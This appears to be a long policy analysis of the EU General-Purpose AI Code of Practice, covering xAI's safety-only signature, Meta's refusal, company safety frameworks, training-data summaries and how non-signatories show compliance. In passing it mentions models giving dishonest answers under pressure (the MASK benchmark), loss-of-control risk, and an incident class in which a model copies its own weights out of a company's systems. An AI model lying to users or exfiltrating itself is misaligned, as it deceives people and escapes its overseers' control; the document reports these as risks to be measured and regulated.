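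One of the two law professors who drafted the copyright chapter has since argued that there are now three codes in practice, one for documentation, one for copyright and one for systemic risk. The Commission published the chapters as three separately authored documents, and it accepted a signature that Article 56(7) does not cover. If Article 56(7) does not rule out xAI's choice, it should not rule out other partial signatures, so a company could sign only the Transparency chapter or only the Copyright chapter.

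The structure of the Act supports at least part of this argument. Articles 53 and 55 each separately allow providers to rely on a code, so a company that uses the Code only for Article 55 is doing what that article describes. This helps xAI more than it would help a company that wanted to separate transparency from copyright, since both fall under Article 53.

A court will probably never have to decide whether a company may sign only some chapters. A partial signatory has no reason to argue that the document it relies on lacks a legal basis, and there is no dispute as long as the Commission accepts the signature. A publisher angry about xAI's refusal to sign the copyright chapter would gain little from a lawsuit, even if it found a way to bring one. A ruling that companies must sign everything or nothing would cancel xAI's safety signature without binding it to the copyright chapter.

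Before the Code took effect, developers had asked the Commission to let them choose which chapters to sign. Many people in the creative industries opposed this, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Provides Guidelines for Complying With AI Act* (2025), because they expected many signatories to skip the copyright chapter. So far, xAI is the only partial signatory on the Commission's list, and the 21 companies listed as full signatories all accepted the copyright chapter.

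### xAI's position, duty by duty

xAI's status differs from one duty to the next. The table assumes that its leading Grok models carry systemic risk, as the company's current safety framework does. The exemption for open-source models is therefore not available to them.

| Duty under the Act | Can xAI rely on the Code? | What xAI has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | No; it must show alternative adequate means | Model cards, which cover part of the subject |
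| Information for firms building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No; it must show alternative adequate means | Model cards |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | No; it must show alternative adequate means | Short passages in its training-content summaries |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | The Code does not cover this duty | Summaries for Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and a voice model |
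| Model evaluation and adversarial testing, Article 55(1)(a) | Yes | Test results in model cards |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) | Yes | Safety framework |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | Yes | A section of the safety framework |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Yes | A section of the safety framework |

Signing only the safety chapter leaves a smaller gap for documentation than for copyright. xAI must give the AI Office Model Reports, which overlap with the technical documentation on testing and evaluation, so the office should receive some of that information anyway. The safety chapter contains nothing comparable for copyright.

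### The safety framework after signing

xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025, three weeks after its announcement. It dealt with two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks came under malicious use, but there was no category for harmful manipulation, the remaining risk that the Code makes compulsory.

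The document did set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second limit was very lenient. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training its models to refuse plainly criminal requests, because outside tests had found the models less capable than a human professional.

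That autumn, Drew reported in The Information that xAI had not followed its own safety policy (*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*).

xAI rewrote the framework at the end of the year, but for a different law. The version of 30 December 2025, in which xAI (2025) set out how it complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, kept the two categories and both numerical limits. It adopted the Californian definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

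xAI's model cards changed sooner than its framework. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, described tests of whether the model refused harmful requests, and described filters that blocked some of those requests. By 7 April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had sections on all four risks that must be assessed under the Code, including harmful manipulation.

xAI updated its framework to reflect the safety chapter on 30 June 2026, eleven months after its announcement and about a month before enforcement began. The new version (xAI, 2026) cites the chapter, uses its terms and names the same four risks. In it, the company promises to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and not to develop, release or use a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable. It also says it will protect its systems against state-sponsored attackers, whom the Code's minimum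 list leaves out. Grok 4.5 reached the EU market exactly two weeks after the update, the shortest interval the Code allows between confirming a framework and releasing a model.

The new text is weaker than the old one in one respect. Its section on accepting risk mentions "risk tiers" and "safety margins" without defining them, and it no longer includes the two numerical limits, so outsiders can't check a Grok model against even a lenient published number. The passage on model evaluation lists many methods, from benchmarks to red-teaming, but not the independent outside evaluators that the Code requires by default. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, which may be more detailed.

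In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts gave xAI an F overall and a D for its safety framework. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure linked a breach to a decision about release. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the experts did not see the 30 June version of the framework. That version adds such a procedure, but it does not show that xAI has ever delayed or changed a release because of it.

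The same index gives little reason to treat signing the Code as evidence of good safety practice. Mistral signed the whole Code and came last of the nine companies, while Meta signed none of it and came fourth with a D+, three places above xAI.

### Training data and copyright without the Code

xAI's first summary of training content under the AI Act is dated 8 July 2026. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company reported more than 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It drew on public datasets, licensed material, other private data, its own web crawler, user data and synthetic data.

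These figures are of little use for comparing Grok with its rivals, because the Commission's template has only three size bands. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard found the same top band for text in the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an open model with just three billion parameters. Maynard also found no public reaction to xAI's filing from the Commission or the AI Office.

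In the template, providers state whether they have signed a code of practice that includes commitments to respect opt-outs from text and data mining. xAI correctly ticked "No", because those commitments are in the Copyright chapter, which it did not sign. Maynard took the answer to mean that xAI had not signed the Code at all. The template has no way to record a partial signature.

Because xAI did not sign the Copyright chapter, its own description of how it handles opt-outs matters more. In the two sentences it gave the subject in the July version, xAI wrote that it respected opt-out signals and gave the example of X users who had opted out of training. It did not explain whether its crawler would obey the instructions on a newspaper's or photographer's own website.

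A second version followed on 12 August, ten days after enforcement began. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), issued under xAI's new name, states that the company respects instructions not to use crawled web content for training and uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude.

Both additions resemble measures in the chapter xAI refused, but they commit the company to less. Providers are asked to list in the template the opt-out protocols they honour, and SpaceXAI named none, not even robots.txt. The Code relies on findings by European courts and authorities, while SpaceXAI consults an American list and does not commit to excluding every site on it. The company had to update the summary anyway, because it released Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, on the same day. The release doesn't explain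 why the passages on copyright grew longer, and the start of enforcement may be part of the reason.

xAI does not appear to have published a separate copyright policy. It does not have to, and the AI Office can ask to see the policy, so the public evidence may understate what xAI has in place.

Other parts of the summary are just as vague. Under the heading for the most relevant domain names, the first version listed only types of website, such as patent databases and community sites, and the second added one name, X. Both versions confirm that the company trains on user data and refer readers to its privacy page. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre on large AI models, had earlier scored xAI zero for telling users about this.

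The summary is still more informative than the disclosure xAI published for California in December 2025, which gave the size of its datasets as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" and did not name its crawler. xAI has also used the EU template for other products, including in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), published on 29 July.

It is less clear when summaries were due for xAI's earlier models. xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and Grok 4.20 in April 2026, both after the duties had begun to apply, yet Maynard describes the Grok 4.5 summary as the company's first. If the earlier releases were new models on the EU market, their summaries were due at launch. If they were updates of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, xAI has until August 2027. The company's California disclosure says training began in September 2024 for Grok 4 and May 2025 for Grok 4.1,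 which suggests but does not prove that they are separate models.

### Who provides Grok now?

The Commission lists the signatory as "xAI", but the company has since changed its owner and name. Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In May, Musk announced that xAI would dissolve as a separate company and become part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026).

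The company's later documents suggest that this meant a change of name. Taken literally, it would have left the Code without its only partial signatory. The training summary of 8 July names xAI LLC as the provider of Grok. The version of 12 August names SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC", with the same address in Palo Alto and the same authorised representative in Tallinn. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 12 October, are an agreement with SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company that now trades as SpaceXSI. The model card for Grok 4.6 does not entirely fit with these documents, because in it SpaceXAI describes itself as a trading name of XAI LLC.

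A company's commitments normally survive a change of name or owner, so xAI's signature probably still stands. The Commission still listed xAI under its old name in September 2026, and there is no sign that the company has used its right to withdraw. However, the list does not show which legal entity signed. If it was a parent company that disappeared in the merger, whether the signature still stands would depend on how SpaceX carried out the deal.

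SpaceX itself is not on the list. But in its first filing for a share sale, in May 2026, it told investors that the AI Act was among the regulatory risks facing xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

### Proceedings under other EU rules

The best-known European case about Grok is a Commission investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and does not concern the Code. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to undress and sexualise real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

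That law also uses the term "systemic risk", but for risks connected with very large platforms such as X rather than with advanced models. xAI's signature gives X no defence in the investigation, nor would signing the other two chapters have done so. A finding against X would not by itself prove that xAI had breached the AI Act. But if the model that produced the images carries systemic risk, the same events could matter under the incident-reporting commitment in the chapter xAI signed.

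The Code does not cover the labelling of AI-generated content either. Labelling falls under Article 50 of the AI Act, which provides for a separate code of practice. *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that SpaceXAI planned to add an invisible watermark to Grok's text from 7 November 2026, citing the Act as the reason.

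## Why did Meta refuse, and do its objections hold up?

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet's report for Euronews, quotes Kaplan's two objections, that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

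Kaplan did not name any of those measures or say what was uncertain, but he predicted that the Code would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe and "stunt" European companies that wanted to build on them. The claim about European companies is hard to reconcile with the Transparency chapter, which mainly benefits those companies. The heaviest commitments, on safety, would not apply to most European start-ups, since few develop models with systemic risk.

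### Support from European companies and Washington

Kaplan pointed to European businesses that had also criticised the EU's rules. He wrote that 44 large companies, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, had signed a letter earlier that month asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to TipRanks, a financial news site that reproduced much of his post. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that some European AI companies, including Mistral, had asked the Commission to delay the AI Act by two years, and that it declined.

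Asking to delay the Act is different from objecting to the Code. A delay would have helped every developer, whether or not it signed, but refusing the Code did not postpone Meta's duties, which began two weeks later. Most of the companies Kaplan named are more likely to buy general-purpose models than to develop them. Mistral, which does develop them, signed the whole Code after failing to get the delay. The industrial companies got part of the delay a year later, when the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

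The US government also opposed the Code. Torchio and Goodger (2025) write in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, that US officials tried to influence the discussions while the experts were still drafting. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that when the Commission confirmed the Code on 1 August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign.

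Meta's refusal is evidence against that accusation, because no rule penalises a company for staying out. Companies still faced some pressure to sign. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives a company a financial reason to join a scheme it dislikes.

### How uncertain was the Code's legal position?

On the Friday of Kaplan's post, the member states and the AI Office had not finished assessing the Code, and Kroet reported that the member states might approve it as early as 22 July. The Commission released its guidelines for providers only that Friday, so companies had had almost no time to read them together with the Code.

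The doubt about what kind of approval the Code needed lasted another year, until the Omnibus. The safety chapter also relies on terms such as "state of the art", whose meaning changes as research advances.

Kaplan's first charge therefore had some basis in July 2025, but it is weaker as a reason for refusing. Most of these doubts concerned how much protection a signature would give, and a company that refuses gets none. Signing was also easy to reverse. Refusing adds a new uncertainty, because the company must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and nobody knew then what the AI Office would accept.

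Staying out did reduce one kind of legal risk. A signatory makes many specific promises, such as giving evaluators enough time or reporting a cybersecurity breach within five days, and the AI Office can check each one. A company bound only by the Act can argue about what the Act's broad wording requires. The value of that freedom depends on how patient the regulator is.

### Do the measures go beyond the Act?

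Any useful code has to contain details that the Act leaves out, so new details alone are weak evidence that the code adds duties. A better test is whether a company could ignore a measure and still do everything the Act requires. If it could, the measure adds a duty. A measure that only describes a way to carry out an existing duty does not add one.

The table applies this test to four disputed topics (outside evaluation, infringing output, open-weight models and the range of risks) and to the reports that signatories send to the AI Office.

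| Subject | What the Act requires | What the Code asks of signatories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Independent outside evaluators by default, in addition to internal tests | Adds a duty |
| Infringing output | A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Proportionate technical steps against infringing output, and a ban on infringing uses | Mostly specifies a duty |
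| Open-weight models with systemic risk | The full set of duties, with no open-source exemption | The full safety process, with a few allowances | Specifies a duty |
| Range of risks | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Four compulsory risks and a search for others | Specifies a duty |
| Reports to the AI Office | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents without a request | A Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report without a request | Adds a duty |

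The requirement for outside evaluation is Meta's best example of the Code going beyond the AI Act. Article 55 specifies what kind of testing a provider must do, but not who must do it. A company with excellent internal testers could plausibly satisfy the article without hiring outside evaluators, but it would not meet the Code unless it qualified for one of the two exceptions.

A good argument for the rule is that a company has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe. Torchio and Goodger welcome the added scrutiny and expect it to become the norm for new models, because companies want each release to differ from the last and so will seldom qualify for the exception for models "similarly safe" to earlier ones. That makes the rule more valuable to the public and more expensive for developers, but it is still an addition to what Article 55 requires.

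The copyright measures are closer to the Act. Article 53 specifically requires a copyright policy to respect opt-outs, which concern training data, while the Code also covers what the model produces. But a model that reproduces a protected song may infringe copyright whether or not its developer has signed the Code, so a policy for complying with copyright law would be incomplete if it ignored that risk. The ban on infringing uses goes a little further because it concerns customers' conduct, but complying takes only a clause in the terms of use or, for an open-source model, a warning in the documentation.

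Torchio and Goodger make the stronger claim that this chapter reverses the traditional burden of proof in copyright disputes by making developers show that they have the right to use material. That would add considerably to the Act, but a voluntary code cannot change what a publisher has to prove in a national court. Their main complaint is the opposite of Meta's. They consider the measures too vague and too focused on web crawling to change how large companies collect data.

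Open-weight models raise a different problem. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer see how people use those copies or withdraw them if something goes wrong. Companies that sign the Code nevertheless agree to monitor their models after release and to choose safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. These commitments would have been awkward for Meta in July 2025, when it was best known in AI for publishing the weights of its Llama models.

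The awkwardness comes mainly from the Act, whose open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) makes this point about Meta's recent releases. A developer of such a model must mitigate its risks and track serious incidents, even if other people run it on computers the developer can't see. Meta still faces this difficulty after refusing the Code, and it gave up the Code's allowances, such as the waiver of the security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

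The Code covers a broad range of risks because the Act defines systemic risk broadly. The drafters tried to narrow that range. According to Torchio and Goodger, the Code's second draft separated "systemic risks" from "additional risks for consideration", and the third gave the second group an even weaker name. Critics objected that the Act contained no such ranking and that the ranking made serious concerns, such as large-scale discrimination, optional.

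The final text dropped the two lists. A signatory must examine the four compulsory risks and then consider whether others are systemic, such as risks to mental health or from child sexual abuse material. A developer might reasonably dislike such an open-ended search, but a non-signatory has to do much the same, because Article 55 requires it to assess systemic risks and doesn't limit them to those four. The Code probably makes the Act easier to follow here.

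Reporting is the other area where the Code requires more, because signatories send their Framework and Model Reports without waiting for a request. Torchio and Goodger think even this is too late, since the AI Office may not receive the full report until the model is on the market. They want companies to share interim reports earlier.

Kaplan was therefore right that some measures go beyond the Act, but "far beyond" is an overstatement. These measures add requirements about who tests a model and when the regulator sees the results. The duties to test the model, reduce its risks and document both are already in the Act.

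Other critics thought the Code did too little. Rights holders and civil society groups said it left developers too much freedom, and Torchio and Goodger found that the drafters had made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months of drafting. For example, they dropped the whistleblower protection that earlier drafts had included, although the final text still treats non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture. This criticism makes it harder to describe the Code as a one-sided victory for regulators, but it doesn't disprove Meta's charge, because a text can exceed the Act in some places and fall short of it in others.

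Two weeks after Kaplan's post, the Commission formally found the Code adequate. That finding does not settle Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act, because a code could cover all the Act's duties and still add others. The Parliament and the Council later addressed the objection more directly by confirming in the Omnibus that codes have little legal force. Any measure that goes beyond the Act binds only the companies that chose to sign, and they can leave.

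Meta's remaining objection is a practical worry that the AI Office could come to treat the Code as the normal standard for everyone. A company that never agreed to outside evaluation would then have to explain why it went without it.

### Other explanations for the refusal

Kaplan's statement was so short that it leaves room for other explanations of Meta's refusal. Meta has not confirmed any of them, and each is inferred from the company's circumstances.

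The first explanation is that Meta wanted to keep publishing its models' weights without making promises it could not keep once they were out. That would have been a sensible concern in 2025, but it became less pressing in April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, with closed weights. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the release as a turn away from the open-weights strategy. Meta still had not signed three months later, but it has continued to publish some weights, so the concern may not have disappeared.

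Meta may also have refused because it feared that claimants suing over its training data would quote the promises in the copyright chapter in court. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also train on material from the web, and all three signed that chapter.

Neither explanation accounts well for Meta's refusal of the entire Code. Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, if copyright had been the only obstacle, or tried to sign only the other two chapters if the only obstacle had been open weights. Meta could not be sure on 18 July that the Commission would accept a partial signature, but it has known since August 2025 that the Commission accepted xAI's.

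A bargaining strategy would explain a complete refusal better. Torchio and Goodger write that industry, and foreign companies in particular, repeatedly said during the drafting that they did not intend to sign. They cite a February 2025 Euronews report about a senior Meta official, published five months before the final text existed. Meta then announced its decision before the member states had approved the Code and while other companies were calling for a delay. A public refusal then could have strengthened the case for weakening the law.

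If that was the plan, Meta gained little from it. The Omnibus left the duties of general-purpose model providers and their timetable unchanged. It did remove the Commission's power to give a code "general validity". That change benefits a company outside the Code, but there is no evidence that Meta's refusal caused it.

Meta refused the General-Purpose AI Code, but in July 2026 it agreed to sign the AI Act's separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), who runs Meta's public policy in Europe, presented the decision as a continuation of work that Meta had begun in February 2024 and warned against "additional regulatory complexity". The simplest reading of the two decisions is that Meta signs codes that require roughly what it already does.

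### Meta's own safety framework

Meta had a safety policy before the Code existed. It published the first version, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, unlike the first, loss of control. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous" and does not mention the AI Act.

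The change log shows that Meta's original policy was to stop developing models at the "critical" risk level and not to release those at the "high" level. The labels are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", but in both cases Meta says it will release the model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

Other changes made the policy stricter. Meta used to rate a model as high or critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now the model generally needs only to "substantially contribute" to one. That should catch more models, because a model can contribute to an attack without being indispensable. The new labels do not by themselves make Meta's policy weaker than a signatory's, because the Code also lets a company continue once it has reduced an unacceptable risk.

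The framework would still leave gaps if the AI Office compared it with the Code:

- Harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks, is not among the framework's three areas. Meta treats radiological and nuclear risks as an emerging subject that needs more research.
- Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate", while the Code makes independent evaluation the default.
- The framework applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Meta can also include a smaller model because of its capabilities, but a model between the two levels could have duties under Article 55 and fall outside the framework.
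- The Chief AI Officer approves releases and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the risk assessments. The Code's preferred structure gives that checking role to an executive with no responsibility for research or products.

The last point matters because Meta also recruited its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, to lead its effort to catch up with its rivals. Meta says that an internal governance team reviews its risk management and that the board oversees compliance. These checks may provide some of the independence that the reporting line lacks.

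In other respects, Meta promises more public disclosure than the Code requires. It says it will publish a "preparedness report" with every frontier release, describing its tests, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model. Signatories do not always have to publish even a summary of their Model Reports. However, Meta may remove trade secrets from its public reports, which signatories can't do in the versions they send to the AI Office.

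The framework also gives example numerical limits. Once a model can do certain difficult tasks, such as software work that would take a professional at least two hours, Meta looks for a score of at least 40% on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI once used for its own release limit. Meta describes these figures as illustrative and open to revision.

Meta published the first of these reports for Muse Spark in April 2026. The company said it had tested the model before and after adding safeguards, and concluded that the model was not autonomous enough to create loss-of-control risks. A non-signatory could offer this kind of evidence to the AI Office, but nothing in the announcement shows that Meta has done so.

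### Meta's models and their deadlines

Meta still releases new models in Europe despite refusing the Code. Its European subsidiary placed Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, the day the model launched, according to Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The Act's duties have therefore applied to the model since launch.

Older models have longer to comply. Meta launched its Meta AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, according to its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), so the models behind the assistant at that time should have until 2 August 2027.

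| Model | Release | Access to the model | Deadline under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models behind Meta AI at its EU launch | March 2025 | Through Meta's assistant | 2 August 2027 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed weights | From release |
| Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | Through Meta's assistant | From release |
| Muse Glimmer | 2026 | Open weights | From release |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Weights undecided at release | From release in the EU |
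| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed weights | From release in the EU |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open weights | From release in the EU |

Muse Wonder is the most capable of these models. Wang said it matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin wrote at the model's release that Meta's obligations under the AI Act would depend on whether it published the weights. That is true only for a model without systemic risk, and a model as capable as Meta describes would probably pose such a risk. Meta has since decided to keep Muse Wonder proprietary while releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and agentic work, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

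*Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, reports that Muse Image users could tag public accounts and use publicly available content when generating images. Users and organisations, including the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, objected, and Meta announced three days after the launch that it was withdrawing the feature. The episode concerned how a product used people's posts and does not show that Meta breached the AI Act, but it illustrates why the public might want to know what a model was trained on.

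Meta's training summaries provide only part of that information. For Muse Spark, Meta reported more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, visual material and audio, and confirmed that it used posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's interactions with its AI. Meta answered the template's questions about the crawlers' names, the most relevant websites and how it respected copyright opt-outs by referring readers to a page for web developers. It names no opt-out protocol in the summary, and it ticked "No" when asked whether it had signed the Code.

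The dates in the summary are also puzzling. Meta says it last collected training data in June 2026, two months after the model's release. The summary is a second version, dated 8 July, so it may describe training that continued after the release. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, notes that the earlier version is missing.

Signatories have not clearly done better than Meta. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which compares summaries from many developers, gave all three of Meta's assessed summaries a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Most of Anthropic's received the same grades. The paper also lists 46 models whose mandatory summaries the researchers could not find. The list includes models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral but none from Meta, although it may not be complete and does not mention Muse Wonder either way.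 Every provider, signatory or not, must complete the same template, so these results are weak evidence of how well the Code itself works.

There is less to compare on the duties that the Code does cover. In May 2026, Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* listed training summaries as the company's only reports under the AI Act. No public document appears to explain what Meta offers as its alternative adequate means of compliance for technical documentation, copyright or systemic risk. The Act does not require Meta to publish an explanation, and the company may have given one to the AI Office privately.

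## What must a company outside the Code do to show compliance by other means?

A company that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", but neither Article 53(4) nor Article 55(2) of the Act specifies what it should send or when.

The European Commission (2025) wrote in Section 5.1 of its July 2025 guidelines that companies outside the Code "will have to report the measures they have implemented" to the AI Office. It expects them to explain how these measures ensure compliance with the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with those in the Code, as one example of how to do this. A company could instead explain its compliance with the Act article by article, without mentioning the Code.

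The guidelines do not bind companies, and Article 53(4) sets no date for demonstrating compliance, so a company that had sent nothing could argue that it need only do so when the Commission asks. That argument would gain it little time, because the AI Office can ask at any point and Article 53, in the European Commission's current text, also obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary.

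The AI Office expects "proactive reporting" from every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Avoiding the Code's commitment to send in risk reports unprompted is therefore a weaker reason to refuse, because companies that don't sign still face a similar expectation.

### Filing through EU SEND

Providers must submit their documents through EU SEND, a platform that the Commission uses for confidential exchanges. The European Commission lists five kinds of document for it:

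- notifications of a model with systemic risk
- requests to reassess a model that the Commission has designated as carrying systemic risk
- reports of serious incidents
- Safety and Security Frameworks and Model Reports from signatories
- reports from companies that have not signed the Code on how they "intend to comply" with the Act

The wording of the last category differs slightly from the guidelines, which ask for measures already implemented. A careful company would describe both its current and planned measures. The category also fits a company like xAI badly, because it has signed part of the Code. The sensible course for such a company is to file the Framework and Model Reports as a signatory and use the last category for transparency and copyright.

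Technical documentation and copyright policies have no separate category, probably because the AI Office normally receives the documentation only on request and the Act does not require anyone to submit a copyright policy unprompted.

### Duties with no alternative

Article 53(4) lets companies choose how to prove compliance, but not which duties to carry out. Three of these duties leave little room for a company's own method.

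The first is the public summary of training content, which follows the Commission's template. According to the European Commission, the company must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If the company trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would materially change the summary.

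The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls for more detail about some sources than others.

| Source of training data | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Their names |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Limited information, because the rights holders already know about the deal |
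| Other private datasets | Names only if the datasets are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it has scraped | The crawlers, their behaviour, the period of collection, the kinds of content, and the most important domain names |
| Users' data | Minimal information about the types of data and the products they came from |
| Synthetic data | The names of general-purpose models on the market that generated it, or a description of any others |

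"The most important domain names" means the top 10%, ranked by how much content the company scraped from each. A large company that trained on pages from 200,000 domains would list 20,000. A small or medium-sized company with the same data would list 1,000, because its limit is 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A photographer whose site falls below the cut-off cannot tell from the list whether the company used the site. The Commission recommends that companies answer questions about particular domains from people in this position, but this is voluntary. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether the company trained on a particular photograph.

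Few providers were quick to publish training-content summaries, even though the template was mandatory, and signing the Code had made no visible difference by January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. They found five, none from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models by then.

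A company's second duty, under Article 52, is to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after the company knows that the model will. The company may argue that its model is unusual and poses no such risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

A company cannot reliably avoid the systemic-risk obligations by keeping its model just below the threshold. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the Commission may change the threshold as technology develops, and a model below it can still be classed as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

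The third duty is to report serious incidents. The AI Office considers this duty to cover much the same events as the Code's list, including a cybersecurity breach in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code's deadlines of 2 to 15 days therefore bind only signatories. Still, a company that hasn't signed would have trouble defending a much longer delay when its competitors report the same kind of event within a week.

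The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, which asks for the information that signatories have committed to provide (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Neither the Commission nor the Code treats a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to data breach reporting under EU privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice.

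### A gap analysis for an invented company

Suppose a company called Tarnwick is about to release a closed model in the EU. Training took 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Tarnwick has notified the Commission but has not signed the Code. A full gap analysis would cover every measure in the Code's three chapters, but the table shows only three, all from the safety chapter.

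| The Code's measure | Duty under the Act | What Tarnwick does | Evidence it would file | Who produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the model's weights against insiders and skilled non-state attackers | Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | **Matched.** It encrypts the weights, registers every copy and checks the backgrounds of staff with access | A statement of which attackers it intends to withstand, the register of copies, and the report of a simulated attack | Chief information security officer |
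| Have independent outside evaluators test the model | Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | **Met differently.** A separate internal team tests the model, and a university laboratory repeats a sample of the tests | Test plans, full results, random examples of the model's answers, and the laboratory's report | Head of evaluation, with a statement from internal audit on the team's independence |
| Assess the risk of harmful manipulation and define risk tiers for it | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) | **Unmet.** It has no scenarios, tests or tiers | A preliminary estimate of the risk, temporary restrictions on the model, and a plan with dates | Head of safety research for the estimate; head of product for the restrictions; chief risk officer for the plan |

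The matched measure is the easiest to explain because Tarnwick can describe it in the Code's own terms, but Tarnwick still has to show that the protection works. A policy stating that it encrypts its weights is weak evidence. A report from hired attackers who spent six weeks trying to steal the weights, listing the weaknesses they found and the dates Tarnwick fixed them, is much stronger evidence.

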